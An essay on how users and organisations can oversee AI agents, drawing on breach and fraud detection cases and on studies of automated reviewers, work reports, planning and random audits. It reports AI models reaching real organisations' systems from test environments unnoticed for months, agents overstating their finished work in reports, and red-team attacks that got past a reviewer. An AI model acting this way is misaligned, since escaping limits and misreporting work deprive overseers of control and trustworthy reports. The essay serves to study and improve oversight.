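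Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, completed one task with PISTA and one with a stripped-down version that changed the spreadsheet in one go and then summarised what it had done:

| Average result | PISTA | Summary at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Details in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
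| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

Participants understood the agent's work better with PISTA and could correct it with shorter instructions. Twelve of the 16 also felt more ownership of the result. But the spreadsheets were hardly any better, and the extra issues found with PISTA amount to about one for every three sessions. The figure doesn't show what share of the problems was caught, because the researchers didn't plant them and the agent may have made more mistakes in one condition than in the other. It also includes issues that the tool found itself.

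Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires "not improved post-hoc review mechanisms, but active participation" in decisions. Their experiment can't show that improved post-hoc review would be insufficient, because no participants had it. The comparison group had a finished spreadsheet and a summary. A fair test would give another group the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished, and count the errors each group caught.

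Some of PISTA's benefits might remain after such a change. Before it starts, PISTA lists decisions such as how to treat missing values, and five participants said they would have missed certain discrepancies without this list. The list resembles the assumptions in the web-agent studies, and a user could read it before or after the work without following every step. Even in a study, only six of the 16 participants used the feature that reveals the underlying formulas.

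Users who take part while the agent works can correct an error before later steps build on it, which they can't do by reviewing the record afterward. In a spreadsheet, a wrong formula in an early column spoils everything calculated from it, but a user who catches it at once has only that formula to fix. Participants also said that PISTA's steps resembled how they would have done the task themselves, which made departures easier to spot while the agent was still working.

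PISTA may also create false confidence. Sabouri and colleagues describe participants' trust as better calibrated, meaning closer to what the agent deserved. But participants trusted PISTA more even though they completed about as many subtasks without it, and nearly half were unfinished either way. One participant trusted it enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". To show that trust was calibrated, the researchers would need to compare participants' trust in correct steps with their trust in incorrect ones.

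The study doesn't report how much time the pauses take. If an agent pauses eight times per task and each pause takes 30 seconds, the user spends four minutes per task on them. With ten tasks a day, that comes to 40 minutes, as much as reading every log at four minutes each. The user also has to stay nearby, while eight of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent worked. Participants used PISTA for only one 15-minute task after a short introduction, so nobody knows whether they would still read the explanations after several weeks or just click through them.

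The test for whether a log is worth opening also works for a pause, with time in place of money. A pause is worth it if

$$p \times q \times (C_{\text{later}} - C_{\text{now}}) > s$$

where *p* and *q* are again the chances that something is wrong and that the user notices, *s* is the length of the pause, and the two *C*'s are the time it takes to repair the mistake later or now. Suppose 2% of steps are wrong and the user notices half of those mistakes. If a late repair takes an hour and an immediate one takes two minutes, the pause saves 35 seconds on average, so a 30-second pause just pays for itself. If the late repair takes only five minutes, the saving is less than two seconds. By this reckoning, the traveller should take part in the decision to pay for the flight, but not in each decision to archive a message that she could restore with a click.

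## How breaches and frauds were found when logs existed

In the experiments on displays, researchers asked people to judge an agent's work for a few minutes, but many organisations pay people to watch their records all year. After a breach or fraud, investigators reconstruct what happened, often from logs. They can then say whether the logs contained traces of the problem and who noticed it first. These cases involve real losses and people whose job was to watch the records. But the investigators know the outcome, so a trace that looks obvious to them may have looked ordinary at the time.

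### Traces in the victims' own logs

Verizon, an American telecoms company, has published reports on data breaches since 2008. According to Security Magazine's *66-page Report FREE* (2010), the 2010 edition found that 86% of victims had evidence of the breach in their log files, but most of them took months to detect it. Someone outside the victim's company discovered 61% of the breaches.

If both percentages describe the same cases, at least 47% of victims (86 + 61 − 100) had evidence of the breach in their logs but learned of it from someone else. The companies discovered at most 39% of the breaches themselves. That includes breaches they found in other ways, such as an employee noticing a strange file, so they must have found fewer than 39% by reading logs.

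Victims now detect a larger share of breaches themselves, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates breaches for clients. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Victims detected 52% of the breaches themselves, up from 43% the year before, and learned of another 34% from an outside organisation. In most of the remaining 14%, the attackers probably revealed the breach with a ransom demand.

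The median time before someone discovers an intruder has also fallen, from 146 days in 2015 to 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025, according to Mandiant. Better monitoring probably explains part of the long decline. A rise in ransomware may explain part of it too, because attackers reveal themselves when they demand a ransom.

Mandiant found that the median time to detect a breach was nine days when victims found it themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. The difference may simply be that outsiders find the better-hidden intrusions. Mandiant notes that some intruders settle in devices at the edge of a network that often lack standard monitoring. In those cases, there may be no useful log to read.

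"Detected internally" covers detection by an antivirus program, a suspicious colleague or an analyst who goes through the logs, so none of these figures measures how often people reading logs catch breaches or fraud.

### Unanswered alerts at Target

The American retailer Target had software that looked for intruders and alerted its security staff. In late 2013 thieves nevertheless stole the details of about 40 million payment cards, and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives this timeline:

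| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers first enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects suspicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | A newer detection system sends its first urgent alerts |
| 2 December | Stolen data start to leave the network, and more alerts follow |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
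| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

The first urgent alerts came two days before the attackers started moving data out of Target's network, so Target still had time to prevent most of the damage. Target's managers testified that they didn't know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that a security team in Bangalore noticed an alert and passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The failure seems to have come late in the process, after someone had read the alert.

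The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave the team little idea of what was at stake. The committee's staff suggest that the team may have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised many. They don't know how many it raised, because their report relies on press accounts and outside experts. The total number of alerts matters because almost any team could miss one among 50,000 in a week, while ignoring one of five would be a serious lapse.

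The detection system could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off, so removing the software depended on someone following up the alert. Alahmadi and colleagues say turning such features off is common, because security teams worry that a false alarm could shut down part of the business.

### A rule that the State Department wrote

In June 2023 the US State Department discovered an intrusion into Microsoft's email service that Microsoft had missed. The attackers, whom investigators link to China, had got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the department noticed the intrusion. The board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

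Microsoft's MailItemsAccessed log tracks access to mailboxes. The department's security staff, who had dealt with suspicious access for three years, used it to list the applications that accessed the department's mailboxes and establish what each normally did. They then wrote rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when activity departed from that pattern.

Staff noticed anomalies on 15 June, and a rule called Big Yellow Taxi raised several alerts on 16 June. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before. Staff rated the alerts as only moderately serious, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June they had confirmed the intrusion.

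Few if any of the other victims could have done this, because Microsoft provided the log only to customers with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached, and records later showed that the attackers had been in its data since 6 June. Microsoft then turned on the extra logging but couldn't supply earlier entries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same problem when it tried to check what had happened to British victims.

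Buying the licence wouldn't have been enough either. The board heard that this log is so large that few organisations analysed it in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult to do so. It recommended that cloud companies give customers such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. That would let more victims reconstruct an intrusion, but to detect one they would still need someone to write a rule like Big Yellow Taxi.

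The State Department also couldn't stop the intrusion alone, because the attackers were using a stolen Microsoft key that only Microsoft could cancel. They were still getting into the department's mailboxes on 20 June, four days after the alerts, and Microsoft canceled the key on 24 June. The attackers took about 60,000 of the department's emails in all. An agent's user could be in a similar position if she notices a wrong payment but only the bank can reverse it.

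Some of the other victims never saw the warning that someone had broken into their account, some ignored it, and some took it for spam.

### Certificates in a public log

A log can be public and still go unread. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate that confirms the site's identity. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 attackers broke into a Dutch authority and issued hundreds of false ones. The industry responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up certificates. The logs let a website's owner find a false certificate and report it, though they don't prevent one from being issued.

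The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to find websites. Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). All twelve were in the public logs. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

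Outsiders raised the matter on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after Fina issued the first certificate. By then, Fina had cancelled nine of the twelve certificates, five of them within 35 minutes. One of the remaining three had been valid since May.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice. It runs some of the public logs itself and offers customers a tool that warns them about certificates for their websites. "We failed three times," the company wrote. Its tool didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Even if it had, staff couldn't have kept up with the alerts by hand, because Cloudflare hadn't filtered them well enough. And because there were so many alerts, the company hadn't turned them on for all of its own sites.

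The outsiders then had trouble alerting Cloudflare. Its staff misjudged one report on 2 September and another early on 3 September. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team at 10:59 that morning. The team declared an incident at 12:08 and, now that it knew what to look for, had a list of nine certificates by 12:23.

Finding the certificates also took some luck. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 accept a certificate even if it isn't in a public log, so Fina could have left these out. People outside Cloudflare could notice what it had missed because the logs were public.

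### Too many alerts

Cloudflare's staff had more alerts than they could check. Alahmadi and colleagues studied this problem in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But 18 thought that automated systems couldn't do the first analysis of a possible attack without a person.

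The interviewees distinguished false alarms, which report a problem that doesn't exist, from what they called benign triggers, which are accurate but unnecessary. For example, a tool may correctly report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java when the organisation already knows this and needs that version for an old program. Better detection wouldn't remove this alert, because the tool has detected the version correctly and lacks only the information that the organisation needs it.

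An agent's user could get many benign triggers, which are accurate alerts about harmless activity. For example, a warning that the agent has deleted 40 files would be of no use to someone who had asked it to clear out a folder. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking such alerts all day wears analysts out and eventually makes them less responsive. Senior staff at the organisations helped to recruit the study's participants, so people with the strongest complaints may be missing.

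*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and only 0.01% were related to a successful attack.

The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours a day only on alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds per alert on the quietest days and two seconds on the busiest. They didn't have to check every alert individually, because the centre handled some alerts automatically from 2020, and alerts come in clusters that an analyst can judge together. One break-in in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were of the same type.

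Careful analysts can usually tell a real problem from a harmless one. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. They made the correct decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify it correctly.

Even this accuracy doesn't go far when real attacks are so rare. Suppose an analyst is right 83% of the time about both kinds of alert, and one alert in 10,000 is real. The chance that an alert she marks as real actually is real would be

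$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.83}{0.0001 \times 0.83 + 0.9999 \times 0.17} \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 2,000. The two figures come from different centres, and the real accuracy on each kind of alert may differ, but a modest error rate on harmless alerts will always produce far more false alarms than attacks. The State Department's staff had a more manageable task, because their rule picked out a small and specific part of the log.

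These numbers understate the supercomputing centre's success at detecting attacks. Its staff investigated 227 successful attacks over 20 years, and they or someone else detected 66% of them on the same day. Alerts weren't the only source of information. Of the 11 successful attacks in the period that the alert data cover, four left nothing in the network alerts that would have revealed them, so reading those alerts more carefully could have caught at most seven.

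### How employers learn of fraud

Financial accounts are also records that professionals read for a living. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly collects cases of occupational fraud, in which people steal from or deceive their own employer. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, and a typical one had gone on for 12 months, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Internal audit uncovered the next largest share. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audit did, which puts internal audit at roughly 15%.

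Audits and management reviews found fewer frauds than tips did. ACFE's 2018 edition attributed 40% of discoveries to tips, 15% to internal audit and 13% to management review. In an older edition, which The American Genius describes, external auditors found only 3% of the frauds, and 7% came to light by accident. These shares have probably not changed much, since Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* calls the leading methods in 2026 consistent with those in 2024.

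External auditors can understandably miss some thefts, because they mainly check whether the accounts as a whole are accurate. In a large company, a theft of $104,000, the median loss in the 2026 cases, can be too small to matter for that purpose. Investors are even less likely to find such a theft, since they overlooked important changes in annual reports.

A tip may come from someone who read the records, such as a clerk who saw an odd invoice. Employees provided 55% of the tips in 2026, and in the 2024 edition ACFE found that customers sent 21% and suppliers 11%. A customer can notice that a payment never reached her account without seeing the company's books, much as the landlord would notice that the traveller hadn't answered him. The tip then gives an auditor a name or a transaction to look for.

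The ACFE's sample consists of cases that certified fraud examiners investigated, so it isn't random. It leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that employers settled quietly. It probably also leaves out many that a careful manager stopped early. If a manager refuses a false invoice the day it arrives, there may be nothing for an examiner to investigate, whereas an accusation from a colleague is a good reason to hire one. So the 43% may overstate the importance of tips, and the share for management review may be low partly because the sample omits frauds that it stopped early.

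Other evidence suggests that having a second person look at the records helps. Porte Brown reports that median losses were 50% lower at organisations with surprise audits, and 49% lower at those that rotated jobs or made staff take holidays. Someone who covers for an absent bookkeeper sees the accounts and has no reason to hide what is in them. These organisations may also be better run in other ways, so the controls may not account for the whole difference.

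### Agents that reached real systems

AI companies usually keep a full record of what their models do in tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The exercises were meant to run without internet access, but the models had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

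The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed it at the time. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs of internet access. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs.

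The affected organisations hadn't raised the alarm either. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. In one incident, a public software library had automatically removed a harmful file about an hour after a model uploaded it, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic to what was happening in its tests.

The first search also left out some runs that turned out to have had internet access. In August, Anthropic found these runs while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

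Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A person spending four minutes on each flagged record would need about 300 working years to read them all.

Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The dates come from the company, which had little reason to invent a delay that makes it look inattentive, and METR has agreed to conduct an independent investigation. Someone searched the logs only after news from elsewhere, much as people consult Estonia's data tracker more after a news story about personal data.

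### Cases that nobody found

Every figure on breaches and fraud leaves out the cases that remain undiscovered. If *d* is the share of all breaches that anyone ever discovers, then the victims' own share of the total is

$$P(\text{victim detects}) = 0.52 \times d$$

using Mandiant's figure for 2025. If half of all breaches stay hidden, victims detect 26% of them, and if nine in ten stay hidden, about 5%. Nobody knows *d*. The median of 14 days has the same weakness, because it can't include intruders who are still inside.

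The data also leave out some of the best log reading, because an analyst who spots an intruder within ten minutes and locks him out may never need to call Mandiant. Missing these cases could make professionals look worse at reading logs than they are. Missing the undiscovered breaches makes them look better, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) uses data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, so its results depend less on one company's clients. But these contributors also learn only of incidents that someone has noticed.

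Well-documented cases are even less typical. The State Department's rule became famous because it worked, and no official inquiry has examined the rules security teams wrote that never caught anyone.

### What the State Department had that the others lacked

The cases still differ in a useful way, because each had a point from which the problem was visible in some record:

| Case | Starting point | Who noticed | Time until then |
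|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | First known access to its mailboxes | Its own security staff | 2 days |
| Target | First urgent alerts | The Justice Department | 12 days |
| Commerce Department | First known access to its data | Microsoft | 17 days |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | Test run in April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Test run in January | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About 7 months |
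| 1.1.1.1 | First certificate | Outsiders | 561 days |

The State Department's staff had written a rule that automatically checked the log for any application using a mailbox in a way it normally didn't. Someone was responsible for investigating what the rule found, even when it looked like another false alarm.

Each of the slower cases lacked at least one of these. The Commerce Department didn't have the log. Target had automatic alerts, but apparently nobody followed up on them. Cloudflare had people who could find the certificates in minutes, but no rule that covered 1.1.1.1. Anthropic had the records and the means to search them, but it didn't ask whether its models had reached the internet until another company's models had done so.

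The outsiders who spotted the certificates are a partial exception, since it wasn't their job to look. But Cloudflare did nothing about their discovery until it reached people responsible for handling it. Having someone in charge may matter more for acting on a problem than for noticing it.

One clear success is limited evidence, and a specific rule finds only what the person who wrote it thought of. If the attackers had used a familiar application in a familiar way, Big Yellow Taxi might not have raised an alert. A rule that flags any archived message containing the traveller's home address might have picked out the landlord's notice from the other 309 messages. But she would have had to think of that rule beforehand, whereas the State Department's staff had three years of suspicious logins to learn from.

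## Log designs that could make user oversight work

At the State Department, software scanned the log and people investigated the few things it flagged. An ordinary user can't write rules for what to flag, but the company that makes her agent can build them into the product. Other designs change what she reads, when she reads it or who reads it for her. Researchers have tested some of these designs on agents, while the support for others comes from evidence from airports or from calculations.

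### An automated reviewer reads everything

An automated reviewer compares each action with the user's request and passes on to the user only the few that are costly, irreversible or unrequested. Anthropic's version stopped far more of the dangerous commands planted in a test than human testers did. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so it will reach many people who don't write code.

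The reviewer works in two stages. A quick first check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the first one stopped. Anthropic tested both on its employees' ordinary actions and on 52 real actions that had gone too far:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

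For an agent that performs 300 actions a day, the second check reduces false alarms from about 25 a day to one, but also makes the reviewer miss more than twice as many of the actions it should stop.

Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, because they could contain hidden instructions. These limits make the reviewer harder to fool, but they wouldn't have helped the traveller, because the reviewer would have seen a request to book a flight to a meeting and a payment for one, but not the invitation or the message that moved the meeting.

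In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, someone who asks an agent to sort out her subscriptions may not want it to cancel her home insurance.

Choices that look harmless are harder to catch. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to choose a setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups. The agent picked the setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, although the share of relevant cases the classifier found fell from 100% to 33%. Either setting could be right, depending on what the user needs. When an automated review prompted the agent to ask first, the user made the decision and also chose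 accuracy.

Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests how well models find such choices in software projects. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the developer later objected to something the agent had decided. The model gets only the part of the session before the objection and must name the decision that the user should check, citing one or two log entries as evidence. The best of eight models cited a correct entry in only 61% of the sessions.

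In a separate test, three models had to say whether a session contained anything worth raising at all. Half of the 100 sessions did:

| Model | Flagged when there was something to raise | Flagged when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught almost all the problems, but only because it flagged almost everything it reviewed. These models perform far worse than the filter imagined earlier, which caught 90% of the problems while flagging only one session in 20. Newer models may do better, and other kinds of task may be easier to judge.

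In every failure that Sun and colleagues analysed from the real sessions, the model had the relevant log entries, so missing information wasn't the cause. When software grouped the entries by request, action and response, all three models found more of the decisions and raised fewer false alarms.

The benchmark also misses bad choices that the developers never noticed, because their objections determined which decisions counted. A model would get no credit for finding such a choice.

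### Misses that the user can't see

A user can judge a reviewer's false alarms, but she doesn't see the problems it misses. Suppose five of her next 1,000 sessions contain a serious problem. A reviewer that catches 90% of problems would show her four or five of them, and one that catches half would show her two or three. She couldn't tell from her screen which reviewer she had.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's system on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project.

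Even when a reviewer blocks an action, the user may not find out. The coding tool Cursor sends the reviewer's objection to the agent first, so that the agent can try a safer approach. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations lead to at least one interruption. Sending objections to the agent first demands less of the user's attention, but she should still be able to see what the agent tried to do, because an agent that keeps trying to delete things may need a clearer instruction or less access.

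A vendor that reviews its own agent also has a conflict of interest. Strict review makes its product slower and more annoying, and customers may never learn that lenient review caused a mistake. Anthropic promotes automated review partly by saying that users on business plans who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests.

Outside tests can help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer and shared some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tried another set that Anthropic had never seen, which made this a real test of improvement. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. But Anthropic published the results itself, and a vendor can choose which tests to publish.

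### A report that the user can check

When an agent's closing message is wrong, it is usually too optimistic. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in its sample overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked.

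Among the failures that users describe in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% involve an agent that misreported what it had done. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents claimed that the work was complete in all nine reports that the records contradicted. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. Reports of completed work therefore need more checking than reports of unfinished work.

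A better report would put the user's request next to the result, list the agent's assumptions and link each claim to the activity log. The claim "All tests pass", for example, would link to the test run, and if the log contained none, the software would mark the claim as unsupported. The link has to lead to the log rather than to something else the agent wrote, which may repeat the same mistake.

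Software could also count what the agent left out, which is one of the few ways for a log to show something the agent didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In most of these runs, the agent claimed a complete review in its report or didn't mention the gap. The software records which files the agent opens, so it could print "opened 7 of 9 files" without asking the agent. If the traveller's search had returned both messages about the meeting, the report could have shown her that the agent had read only one.

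Such a report can also be short. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined the logs of 96 web tasks. The agents took about 12 steps per task on average, but a reader needed only about three of them to check the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts. Their tool, also called HANSEL, picks out the pages needed to check the answer and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. If an agent looked for a flat in the wrong city, the user can see the mistake and correct the search on the same page.

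In a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort participants needed for tasks they completed correctly, but that result doesn't show whether they caught more errors. The tool also left out about one in seven relevant pages, and a user who sees a tidy set of evidence may not suspect anything is missing. Similarly, the display of requirements and assumptions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

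### The user decides on the plan

A user can also approve a plan at the start instead of approving each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied a system in which an assistant drafts a plan, and the user can add, delete, edit or split steps before the assistant carries it out. People seem willing to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts.

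Approving a plan only works if the agent follows it, and it isn't always clear what the plan is. Coding agents often write a formal task list and also describe their next steps in ordinary text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two in 535 sessions and found little agreement, with an average F1 score of 0.275 out of 1. They differ partly because the list covers the whole job while the text covers only the next few steps. But a user who approves the list hasn't approved everything the agent will decide later.

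A sensible plan can also rest on a wrong fact, such as the date in the traveller's first invitation. A better plan would state the facts and limits that matter, such as "arrive before the meeting starts on Tuesday, spend at most €250, and archive only newsletters from senders you have never answered". Software can check these limits while the agent works. It can't check whether Tuesday is the right day, but the traveller might notice if it's wrong.

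Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's. If the traveller had to type in the meeting date herself, she would either remember that the meeting had moved or look it up. That takes a few seconds and is worth doing for a flight, but nobody would do it for every archived message.

When an agent reaches a limit, blocking the most serious actions is safer than asking the user to approve them. In Yan's experiment, people who had told the assistant to ask first usually approved what it asked for. Claude Code's automated review is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself. The drawback is that blocking also stops unusual but legitimate requests.

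### Notices that arrive in time

Even a perfect notice is useless after the payment has gone through. An agent could therefore wait before it does anything irreversible, and tell the user what it is about to do. If she looks at her notices at random moments, the chance that she sees one in time is

$$P(\text{seen in time}) = 1 - e^{-T/m}$$

where *T* is the length of the delay and *m* is the average time between looks. If she looks every two hours on average, a delay of 30 minutes gives her a 22% chance of seeing the notice. Two hours give her 63%, and six hours 95%. A short delay that seems considerate may therefore do little for someone who is in meetings all day.

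Waiting is also risky, because the fare may rise or the last seat may sell. If the airline allows free cancellation, the agent could book at once and show the traveller the cancellation deadline. The agent also needs a sensible default for when she doesn't respond. It could pay the electricity bill but drop a payment to someone it has never paid before.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for this to be practical. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 0.3% of the actions in their coding sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands. A household agent sends messages and makes payments, so its share of irreversible actions is probably higher.

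Users sometimes need to hear promptly about reversible actions too, as the deadline in the landlord's notice shows. The software would have to find such deadlines in the messages.

### Random samples of the rest

A user can learn something about a reviewer's misses by reading a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag. Suppose she reads 5% of them and notices half of the faults in what she reads. Her chance of finding a fault that occurs in only one session is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If the same fault occurs in 50 sessions, the chance that she finds it at least once is

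$$1 - 0.975^{50} \approx 72\%$$

Random samples are a good way to find an agent's habits, such as always taking the date from the first invitation, but they usually miss one-off mistakes.

The 72% assumes that each time she meets the fault, she has a fresh 50% chance of noticing it. In reality she may be unable to recognise it at all. If half of all users would always recognise the fault and the other half never would, the average chance of finding it drops to

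$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.95^{50}) \approx 46\%$$

Reading more sessions doesn't help the second group, but a different reader might.

She also shouldn't conclude from a clean sample that faults are rare. If she would notice half of the faults and finds none in 60 sessions, up to about 10% of sessions could still contain a fault (at 95% confidence). The software has to choose the sessions, because people tend to pick short or interesting ones.

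### Planted test items

Airport security officers have the same problem as users who check a good agent's logs, because almost everything they inspect is harmless. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that officers then see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise rarely get. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* adds that the tests help the agency evaluate individual officers and plan their training.

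Laboratory experiments suggest that planted items also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 students, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays that always contained a target into the 150 ordinary ones, and told the students afterwards where the target had been. The students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays, compared with 68.0% when there were no extra displays.

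Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted displays, but didn't examine more letters. In another experiment, when all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. Planted duplicate payments might therefore help a user spot real duplicate payments but not wrong dates. The company would have to vary the faults and keep adding new ones.

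Planting problems in logs could greatly reduce users' trust. Unlike airport officers, who are trained employees and know about the tests, an agent's user wants to know what happened to her money. If she sees a fake payment, she may ring her bank before she learns that it was a test. She may also come to dismiss real problems. If one session in 200 contains a real problem and one in 20 contains a planted one, only about 9% of the problems are real, so she could reasonably assume that the next one is a test.

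A company could reduce this problem by asking for consent, using fictional tasks in a separate practice area, and revealing each test as soon as the user responds. But tests in a practice area measure attention less well because the user knows she is being tested. Planted items seem better suited to employees whose job is to review agents. For them, Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed items as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that employers could turn this safety measure into surveillance by using the results to judge staff.

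### Someone else is paid to read

Few users have the time or skill to check an agent properly, but many users can share the cost of a paid auditor. If a service has 100,000 users and an auditor reads 1,000 random sessions at $2 each, the audit costs two cents per user. If 1% of sessions contain a certain fault and the auditor notices it half the time, the chance of finding it at least once is over 99%.

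The auditor would be reading other people's messages and payments, so users would have to agree, or the software would have to remove personal details. Removing those details would hide some mistakes. An auditor could notice that an agent ignores later messages about a meeting, but not that a particular message mattered to the traveller.

A consumer organisation could avoid most of the privacy problem by opening its own test accounts. It could fill an inbox with invented messages, including a rescheduled meeting and a landlord's notice, and compare how different agents handle them. It could also publish each reviewer's miss rate, which users can't measure themselves. The results would go out of date quickly. When Anthropic published a comparison with a rival's automated reviewer in August 2026, it noted that the rival had released a new version the week before.

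Employers can read the logs of agents that their staff use, and they have a direct interest in preventing expensive mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit when an agent's work is approved. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on how many contracts an agent sends out is a poor choice to check those contracts.

### Designs that wear out the reader

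Each of these designs takes some of the user's attention, and a product that combines them all could be as tiring as the log it was supposed to replace. Mitchell and colleagues sum up this danger as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also describe how this could get worse over time. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. But a tired user approves whatever is easy to skim. This training could then lead agents to write confident, simplified reports that win quick approval, which would make users even less careful. This mechanism is possible but has not yet been observed. A company could guard against it by treating approvals as proof of quality only when an independent check agrees.

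Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. A company that adds a question before each payment could lose customers to one that doesn't, so it makes sense to save such questions for the few decisions where a mistake would be expensive.

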